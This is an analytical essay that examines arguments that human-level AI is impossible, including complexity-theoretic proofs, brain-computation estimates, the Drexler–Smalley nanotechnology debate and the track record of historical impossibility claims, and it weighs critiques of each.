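Their definition of the task represents each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of a fixed number of bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

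Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would qualify, and ε(n) is a margin above chance. The margin can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The probability that Ingenia's method succeeds can also be small, under the same condition.

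The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Give it the puzzle's examples in place of human behaviour, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
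4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Like nearly all results of this kind, the proof assumes that the hardest problems in a large class called NP have no fast solution. This conjecture is unproven, but almost every computer scientist believes it.

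Only the third step is in dispute. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that this step replaces data about people with data from an arbitrary source. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore shows only that no tractable method can learn from every source of data, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. The conclusion about AI would also require showing that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

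Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would then establish that no machine can tractably learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would also establish that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

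Human behaviour is much more structured than arbitrary data. A person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves, for example, and someone writing English produces very few random strings of letters. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns, and learning can be easy when those biases suit the data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Nobody has proved whether a design suited to human behaviour exists, and Guerzhoy does not claim otherwise.

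The proof could still work if some part of human behaviour were as hard to learn as the puzzle. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, and a machine could not learn to predict the output of a secure cipher without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure would not be interesting, because the task may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and no person could do it either if the data leave out a secret key.

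Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, better conditions than any real engineer has. Such a bound holds only if every simplification makes the task easier. Perfect data makes it easier, but allowing the data to come from any source makes it harder, possibly by an enormous amount. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

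They also conclude that existing AI systems, being built by tractable methods, must fail even the low standard in their definition and must be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". This can be checked against what those systems do. The standard is very low because a random reply almost never succeeds. Suppose the behaviours are replies of 100 characters, using 26 letters and the space. There are about 10¹⁴³ such strings. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were things a person might say in reply to a given question, a random string would qualify once in 10⁴³ attempts. A chatbot that gave a human-like reply to one question in a hundred would beat chance by nearly one percentage point, and today's chatbots do far better than that on everyday questions.

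The definition concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite test could show that a system meets it. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that any present system fails in the situations people give it. Van Rooij and colleagues cite careful tests in which AI systems behave differently from people. These differences matter for using the systems as models of the mind, which is the paper's main concern, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than chance.

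### Hard problems and typical problems

A looser argument from complexity is that AI could match people but could not go far beyond them. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so a machine with far more computing power would solve only slightly bigger ones. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that some mathematical problems are so hard that people who work on them need never fear for their jobs.

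Naam applied the idea to AI systems that design their successors. He said that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of how intelligent it is, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure is the square root of 2 (1.41) divided by 2. This seems to be a slip, because by the same rule a team with an intelligence of 1 would have built an AI with an intelligence of 1, not the 2 that Naam supposes. If we adjust the scale to fit what the team achieved, the AI's successor has an intelligence of 2.83, the next one has 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is right that progress slows down on these assumptions, but one of them is that no generation has more time or hardware than the last, and the difficulty rule itself is a guess.

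Branwen replies that complexity results usually describe the worst case, while agents in the real world mostly face typical cases and can accept approximate answers. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. No known method solves every instance quickly. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for an instance with 85,900 cities, which has more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, and a delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap.

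Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. It describes how running time grows with the size of the input, n, so it doesn't distinguish between two machines even if one is a million times faster. In the same amount of time, the faster machine can handle an input a thousand times larger if the problem takes n² steps, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, n can increase by only about 20. Naam's argument is therefore much stronger for exponential problems than for quadratic ones, but his calculation about successive AIs used a quadratic one.

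Engineers can also change the problem. Branwen gives the example of warehouse robots, which may navigate worse than people but work well once somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Chess and Go on boards of any size are at least as hard as the problems Myhrvold had in mind, but computers have beaten the best human players at both on ordinary boards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, makes the same point about conflict with machines. To defeat us, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours. They would not have to solve every hard problem quickly, because we can't either.

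Computational complexity does limit some capabilities. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, since a cipher that was hard to break only in the worst case would be useless. If they have chosen well, no AI running on ordinary computers will compute the keys, however clever it is. Writing a persuasive letter or designing a better chip is not a task chosen for its difficulty, so someone who claims that complexity theory limits how well a machine could do these things needs to show that typical cases are hard and that good approximations are hard to find too, which neither Naam nor Myhrvold does.

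### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more sweeping claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because of the kind of system the brain is. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument from the book's 2023 edition. Leaving out his restatements, it runs:

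1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

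Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it has certain features that ordinary statistical models can't capture. Averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information, so measurements from one period may be a poor guide to the next. Its behaviour also depends on more than the last step or two of its history. For example, what someone says in a conversation may depend on a remark made an hour earlier.

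Rapaport, an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, objects that the fourth premise is nearly true by definition. The book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to predict them reliably, so calling the brain complex assumes most of what the argument needs to prove. He also notes that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems contradicts them, since it states that complex systems are algorithmic and rejects the idea that we can never understand them.

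Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth premise by reviewing the available kinds of model and finding that none fits. At one point they write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport replies that a type nobody has invented yet might still fit. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to prove that no possible type would fit, and they offer no such proof. At most they have shown that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics.

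Dependence on history is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because a process that depends on its last thousand steps depends only on its present state if that state includes those steps. Language models do something similar when they take the whole conversation so far as input.

Even if the fourth premise is true, the argument fails without the third, which says that a machine must emulate the brain to match it. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, or reproducing how it works inside, from simulating it, by which he means only producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers want at most to simulate the brain. He also asks whose brain the machine must emulate, since people vary widely in intelligence and a machine would only have to fall somewhere in the human range.

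Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot take part in a conversation as people do, because we cannot build models that predict what will happen in one. But people can't make such predictions either, and a machine doesn't need to make them to behave like a person. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, no model can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next spring, but climate scientists routinely run simulations that produce realistic springs. Similarly, a program could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what you or I would have said in its place.

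The book also sets a standard of accuracy that people don't meet. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the cars should be compared with human drivers and judged by whether they reduce the total number of serious accidents, even if they sometimes have accidents that no person would have had. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, although nobody has proved mathematically that they are safe.

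Language is the best test of the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that machines cannot learn it because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Language models have since learned from samples of text to translate, summarise, write working programs and answer questions on almost any subject, without anyone first building a predictive model of the brain. If Landgrebe and Smith replied that this is still not mastery, they would have to say what a machine with mastery could do that a language model could not, and show that the brain's complexity prevents it.

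## Existing brains, cells and machines as proof of possibility

A common reply to arguments like Landgrebe and Smith's is that human intelligence already exists in an organ that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so no law of nature forbids it.

The reply relies on one of the least disputed rules in the logic of possibility, that whatever is actual is possible. If something exists, it is compatible with the laws of nature, including any that nobody has discovered. An argument of this kind, called an existence proof, needs only two premises, that the thing exists and that the description fits it. It doesn't have to state a law or assume anything about how the thing works. For example, anyone who had watched a bird could be sure that heavier-than-air flight was possible, centuries before physicists understood lift.

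Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that one feasible design is enough to show that something can be done, whereas a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, including those nobody has imagined, which only a general law or a theorem can do. Their example is the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A long run of failures may be good evidence that a task is hard, but it does not prove that it is impossible.

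An existing case also refutes any argument that would rule it out. According to Freitas and Merkle, early critics of molecular machines said that thermal jostling and quantum uncertainty made all such machines impossible. Living cells are full of molecular machines, so the argument had to be wrong, even if no one could find the mistake. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this kind of refutation because they argue that engineers cannot model human intelligence, not that matter cannot produce it.

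### What one brain proves

An existence proof strictly covers only the case that exists. Human brains prove that a warm, wet network of 86 billion nerve cells, which grew from a fertilised egg and learned from other people for two decades, can do what people do at human speed. Any claim beyond this needs another premise.

| Claim | What it needs besides the existence of brains |
|---|---|
| A silicon machine could match a person | Chips can do whatever it is in neurons that matters for intelligence |
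| Engineers could build one | People can find a design that evolution found by trial and error |
| It could run on 20 watts | Chips can do the work as efficiently as neurons |
| It could think a thousand times faster | Signals, memory and cooling can keep up |
| It could far surpass every human | Ability keeps rising beyond the human range |

Some of these premises are well supported. For example, chips already do many things that once only brains could do, which is good evidence for part of the first premise. But the support comes from computer science and from machines that engineers have built. The 20-watt figure is particularly easy to misuse because it describes neurons and doesn't show how much power a chip would need for the same job.

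### Dettmers's estimate of the brain

People can also use the brain to argue that machines will fall short of it. Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs deep learning singularity*, estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, nearly two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer in July 2013. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world, was unlikely this century. He later called AGI physically impossible on classical computers.

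The usual way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by how often neurons fire. With 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each and 200 signals per second, this gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dettmers thinks this leaves out too much. Neurons receive inputs on branches called dendrites, and experiments had shown that dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, which change how the cell responds. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that recognises images by applying the same small grid of weights at every position.

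Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, sets out the resulting multiplication:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

The first two numbers are the number of neurons and the number of time steps per second. The first bracket covers the synapses on a neuron, each at its five most recent time steps. The second covers 250 dendritic branches, also at five time steps each. The formula therefore allows at least one operation for every combination of a synapse, a branch and two recent time steps.

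Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to most of these combinations:

1. A given synapse is usually not on a given branch, so there is no reason to calculate anything about that pair. A program could process each synapse, total the effects on each branch, and pass the totals on. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or 244 times fewer.
2. A program doesn't need to compare every recent moment with every other. It can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step, which removes most of the factor of 25.
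3. At any moment, most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds. Skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten.

Multiplied together, these come to about 60,000, and Byrnes's own rough figure is 50,000. He asks readers not to treat 10²¹ divided by this figure as his estimate, since he is arguing only that Dettmers's number is too high. For an estimate, he defers to Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, whose methods mostly give between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ at the extreme upper end. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident than ever in this part of the post.

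Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it omits much of the brain's biology, including signals travelling backwards into the dendrites, changes in which genes a neuron uses, and non-neuronal cells. Byrnes mainly answers that building a machine inspired by the brain is far easier than understanding the brain in full, so engineers could leave out much of this biology. He admits this is a clash of intuitions, not a rigorous argument.

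Dettmers and Byrnes are partly estimating different things. Dettmers counts the operations needed to imitate neurons in a certain way, and Byrnes asks how many a program would need to get the same result. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the computation needed to simulate a brain is an *upper* bound on what human-level AI needs, because simulation is one way to get it and other ways may need less. Showing that AI is out of reach requires a lower bound on the computation needed for intelligence, which Dettmers's figure doesn't provide, although it may be a lower bound for a faithful simulation.

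There is also a physical reason to doubt that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP per second in the way a chip would. Under the Landauer limit, a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or fewer than seven per FLOP, while today's circuits erase perhaps a thousand. If including the omitted biology raised the FLOP estimate tenfold, the brain could erase less than one bit per FLOP.

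Dettmers considers the objection that aeroplanes fly well without copying the details of birds. He accepts that engineers won't need to copy every detail of the brain, but asks, "Where do we draw the line?" That question is reasonable for someone planning a research programme, but someone who claims impossibility has to answer it by showing that no machine that copies less of the brain's detail could work. Like Wolpert, Dettmers argues that evolution must have optimised an organ that uses so much energy. But evolution did so for animals with a limited food supply, and data centres don't depend on food.

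He also criticizes the claim that we will find better algorithms than the brain's as unfalsifiable, since we could prove it by finding one but could never disprove it. The same is true of every claim that something is possible, unless a law or theorem rules the thing out. This doesn't count against the claim, but it does mean that nobody should believe it merely because it hasn't been disproved.

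Even the full 10²¹ FLOP per second is physically possible. A million H200 chips have that peak speed and would draw about 700 megawatts. Dettmers would presumably raise an objection about network design, that the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, as he argued about the supercomputers of 2015.

### Ribosomes and molecular assemblers

A dispute over nanotechnology also centred on existence proofs. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers", machines that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together with atomic precision. His favourite precedent was the ribosome, the molecular machine that every living cell uses to make proteins. It joins small molecules called amino acids one at a time, in the order specified by the cell's genes.

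Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in 2001 that machines that position individual atoms would "never" arrive. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm*, quotes his argument at length. Smalley argued that how an atom bonds depends on the exact positions of all the atoms near it, so a machine placing one atom would also have to control its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, and the arms' fingers are too fat to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. They are also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental.

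The laws in this argument are sound, since atoms do have a minimum size and do stick. The weak premise is the bridging assumption that an assembler must hold every atom separately. Drexler replied in an open letter, reprinted with the rest of the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, and neither did any assembler he had proposed. As molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them.

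Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he used this precedent to argue against Drexler. He said that enzymes work in water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or most of the other materials of modern technology. In his view, an assembler that used enzymes would be limited to roughly what living things can make, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

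Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right orientation and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want. Because Drexler hadn't supplied a working strategy, Smalley inferred that he implicitly agreed. This confuses epistemic possibility (what could be true given what we know) with nomic possibility (what the laws of nature allow).

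Smalley's premise that controlled chemistry needs water was also doubtful. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Drexler pointed out that researchers had known since 1984 of many enzymes that work without it. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reproduces a letter in which he said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse that premise.

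The physicist Richard Jones thought Drexler's programme would prove much harder than its supporters expected, but he did not think Smalley had refuted it. His Soft Machines piece *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* argues that Smalley's reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. Smalley had said that a robot arm could not guide a reaction along the one path it must follow through a space with a vast number of dimensions. But molecules in a flask react without being guided, usually by following the easiest route from one low-energy arrangement to another. Jones also cited an experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push two molecules together and join them, though this took place at 20 K and the tip also had to inject electrons.

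Jones nonetheless agreed with Smalley that the ribosome does little to support Drexler's machines. In a debate printed as Scott, Jones and Moriarty's *Nanotechnology* (2005), he said that biology proves that sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible, but not that rigid, mechanical ones are. Ordinary machines obey Newton's law, F = ma, in a fairly direct way. Inside a cell, friction is so strong that inertia hardly matters, and the surrounding water constantly jostles everything, so the force on a part is roughly

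F = γv + random force

where γ is the friction coefficient and v the speed. Cells exploit this jostling. Their machines are floppy, and collisions with water molecules supply the movements that make them work. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, is more than 95% efficient at converting energy. Drexler's designs use stiff materials to suppress the jostling, so the success of floppy machines is little evidence that they would work.

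John Storrs Hall, a supporter of Drexler's approach, replied in the same debate that ATP synthase has a motor and a rotating shaft and that bacteria have propellers, while large animals such as cats have no wheels. He inferred that mechanical engineering is especially well suited to the nanoscale. These examples narrow the gap between cells and Drexler's machines a little, but a rotating shaft in a protein is still different from the diamond gears in a vacuum that Drexler proposed.

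Freitas and Merkle rely too heavily on the ribosome when they say it is unclear why proteins should be the only precise structures that such methods can build. Smalley hadn't shown that proteins are the only ones, but the claim that diamond can be built the same way needs evidence about diamond. For that, they cite mostly theoretical work, along with microscope experiments on single reactions. They also suggested that an assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, by analogy with the 45 years between the first hand-operated and the first automatic replicating machines. Nobody has built an assembler, and the existence of ribosomes could never have supported a date for one.

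The US Congress asked for an independent view, which the National Research Council published in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The Council found experimental evidence for several steps beyond what living cells do, including enzymes that work at unusual temperatures and pressures and single phosphorus atoms placed at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. It still concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiencies that such manufacturing systems would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments to test the key ideas.

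Scale was one reason for its caution. In simple self-assembly, nothing corrects mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If one join in a million fails, a product with a million joins comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten million joins about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and cells both detect errors and discard bad parts. An assembler would have to do the same, and making one correct bond doesn't show that it can.

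### Conceiving and designing

The philosopher David Kinney has a similar worry about forecasts of superintelligence. One popular scenario starts with a computer emulation of a human brain and then runs it faster. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kinney said he was wary of moving "from mere conceivability to physical possibility". He said that speeding up an emulated brain might be like accelerating an object to the speed of light and then slightly beyond it, which sounds fine as a thought experiment but makes no physical sense. He added that the sped-up brain might equally be perfectly coherent, and that we don't know which is true.

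Kinney is right to be wary, but people can also calculate whether an imagined machine would work. Drexler's method, which he calls exploratory engineering, is to design devices that nobody has the tools to build yet and test the designs by calculation, using only known physical laws. The National Research Council compares his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of "space elevators" that would hang from cables of a hypothetical carbon material. The first rocket reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but the elevators still don't exist. The Council also warns that people can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it.

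A designer can treat the sped-up brain in the same way, supposing it has to run a thousand times faster than a person. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and light is three million times faster, so the speed of light would permit this even in a machine 3,000 times as wide as a brain. On Dettmers's high estimate, the emulation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP per second. With chips as efficient as the H200, that would take about 700 gigawatts, which is practically impossible for now. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the minimum power under the Landauer limit is about 3 megawatts.

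These calculations make Kinney's comparison look too pessimistic. Under relativity, nothing can be pushed past the speed of light because the energy required grows without limit as an object approaches it. The known limits on computing include no similar barrier at the speed of human thought. However, the calculation assumes that the FLOP in Dettmers's model account for everything that matters in a neuron. Kinney suggests that some of the brain's computation may happen below the level of the neuron, in which case an emulation of neurons and their connections would leave part of it out. Existing brains cannot show whether such an emulation would be enough, because they all rely on cells with their internal machinery intact.

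## How past claims of impossibility have fared

When neither a law of nature nor an existing case settles whether something is possible, people often look at how earlier predictions turned out. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a rule from such predictions in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist, which in physics means one over thirty, is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible.

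Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have used the history of flight and nuclear energy to make a similar point about AI. Ord did so in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). They rely mainly on these cases:

- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The two of them flew in 1903.
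- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day or so, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky thinks that calling an invention "fifty years away" often means only that the speaker can't see how to build it, and that not knowing how feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He doesn't claim that inventions always arrive early.

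### Are these cases typical?

Michael Aird, a researcher who largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky about forecasting, examined their examples and found them weaker than they seem. The evidence for Wright's prediction is his own 1908 recollection of a private remark. Rutherford may have been trying to discourage work he suspected was dangerous. His dismissal also helped to provoke Szilard's idea, so it was no coincidence that one followed the other.

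Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake. He told colleagues that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, and when they asked what he meant, he said 10%. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Most people who heard only "remote possibility" would have guessed a much lower number, so the case is better evidence of poor communication than of poor forecasting.

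Aird also points out that these are a handful of cases from the whole history of technological prediction, and that people probably found them by looking for failures. If experts had made 10,000 predictions and 99% were right, the 100 failures would be more than enough to fill a list. The same list would exist if 99% of the predictions had been wrong, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how often experts are right.

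One reader answered that hand-picked examples can still be informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies have been surprises. This is a fair point, but it supports a much weaker rule than Clarke's.

Lists of failed predictions also leave out the claims of impossibility that held. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept producing them for 250 years, and none has worked. Someone applying Clarke's rule would have wrongly expected one to work. The claim that nothing travels faster than light has also held. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured subatomic particles that seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would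 have, but the cause turned out to be mainly a badly connected cable.

Wright predicted a date, and Fermi was unsure how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which nobody had measured well. Neither claimed that a law of nature made flight or a chain reaction impossible. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that people foresaw both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but that hardly anyone got the timing right until about two years beforehand.

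### Why claims of impossibility fail

Sometimes the physics itself is wrong or incomplete. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years. The largest source of energy he knew of was gravity, which heats the Sun's matter as it falls together. For a star of mass M and radius R, this releases roughly

E = GM²/R

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Sun it comes to about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough to keep it shining at its present 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for some 30 million years. The Sun is actually 4.6 billion years old, because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered. To his credit, Kelvin had added that his conclusion would fail if there were sources of energy still unknown.

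Other claims apply a correct law but rely on a false bridging assumption. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that shooting something to the Moon was impossible. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth's gravity, but a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, supplies less than 1,500, so it could not lift even itself. Bickerton's figures are correct, but he assumed that the explosive has to make the journey. A rocket leaves its burnt fuel behind. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon.

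Rutherford made a similar mistake, if he meant what he said. In 1933, physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, and so few of the particles hit that the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that process, but his conclusion that splitting atoms could not be a practical source of power also assumed that the experimenter had to supply every particle. In a chain reaction, atoms that split release particles that split other atoms.

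People also mistake practical difficulty for physical impossibility. In the early 1900s, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical flying machine. He thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. But the word "known" limits his claim to the technology of his day, and engineers were already building lighter engines.

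These examples come from famous failures too, so they can't show how common each cause is.

Claims with a short deadline are easier to check. At a conference in about 2017, a panel of leading AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% to 90% in two years "regardless of the techniques people use".

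That prediction seems to have held, since the best programs were still well below 80% at the end of 2018. But they passed 90% in 2019, so anyone who took the prediction to mean that neural networks could not do the task would have been wrong within a year of the deadline.

### Dettmers's two forecasts

Dettmers made two forecasts about the limits of AI, five years apart, that are specific enough to check. He knows the hardware well. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes developing methods for running neural networks on less precise numbers, and says Nvidia later built his findings into its chips.

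The first forecast comes from *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, a 2020 thread where users of the forum LessWrong posted their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. Dettmers wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", a view he had held since his 2015 estimate of the brain's computation. He expected hardware to hit its physical limits "within a couple of years". He thought a further improvement of two orders of magnitude was realistic, and that neural networks designed to spread better across many chips might add another one or two. He put the chance of ever getting AGI at zero if quantum computers didn't produce it by about 2037.

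Dettmers's conclusion depended largely on his definition of AGI, which required a system that never made "silly" mistakes. He said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with Ethan Perez, another researcher in the thread. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing methods would lead to AGI, probably between 2024 and 2037. The laws of physics are the same under both definitions. Dettmers judged AGI impossible under the stricter one because of his view of how much computation it takes to avoid silly mistakes, which is a bridging assumption.

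Dettmers made the second forecast in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. By then he defined AGI as a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work. He wrote that GPUs had reached their best performance for the money in about 2018 and would no longer improve meaningfully. Gains since then had come only from one-time features, such as faster memory and arithmetic on 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. That left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling", after which further growth would be "physically infeasible".

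The table sorts his main premises by what they rest on.

| Premise | Year | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be smaller than an atom | 2020 | Physical |
| Signals cannot travel faster than light | 2020 | Physical |
| A given area can shed only so much heat | 2020 | Physical, for a given temperature and method of cooling |
| Larger memories are slower because data travel further | Both | Physical, but how far depends on the design |
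| Smaller printed features have more defects | 2020 | Engineering |
| Beyond some size, adding chips stops helping | 2020 | Engineering |
| Chips with many layers fail too often to be worth making | 2020 | Economic |
| The transformer, the network design behind language models, is close to the physical optimum | 2025 | Engineering |
| GPUs have used up their one-off improvements | 2025 | Engineering |
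| Each equal step of progress needs exponentially more resources | 2025 | Economic |
| Data for training robots is too expensive to collect | 2025 | Economic |

The purely physical premises are true but give the claims of impossibility very little support. Another participant in the 2020 thread showed this for the speed of light. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, nearly the radius of the Moon. A computer the size of the Moon could therefore pass signals as quickly as a brain does.

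The same participant said that the memory problem was "not due to physical law". Nvidia's A100, a leading chip in 2020, could read its 40 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. Solid-state drives costing $40,000 would hold nearly 9,000 times as much, but the drives combined would be no faster than the A100's memory, and they could not send everything to one chip. This bottleneck comes from the memory technologies on sale. The participant listed several ways around it, including new kinds of memory, denser connections between chips, and networks that are only partly active at any time.

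Dettmers also argues in the 2025 essay that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if this is true, that limit is set by food, so it does not support his claim that digital computers are close to "the same limits".

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level software for AI chips at the cloud company Together AI, answered a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that chips running finished models often use less than 10%. He also argued that models lag behind hardware, because the models in use at the end of 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely come into use.

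Going from 20% to full use would make training at most five times as fast. That is a large saving, but Fu's promised tenfold gain has to include other improvements as well, such as training with 4-bit numbers.

The 20% figure is also weaker evidence against Dettmers than it looks, because his theory predicts it. He says a chip designer can easily add more arithmetic capacity, but the memory can't supply data fast enough to use it. When the two men debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Dettmers stressed the difficulty of moving data and Fu stressed the performance that programmers leave unused, and idle chips are consistent with both explanations.

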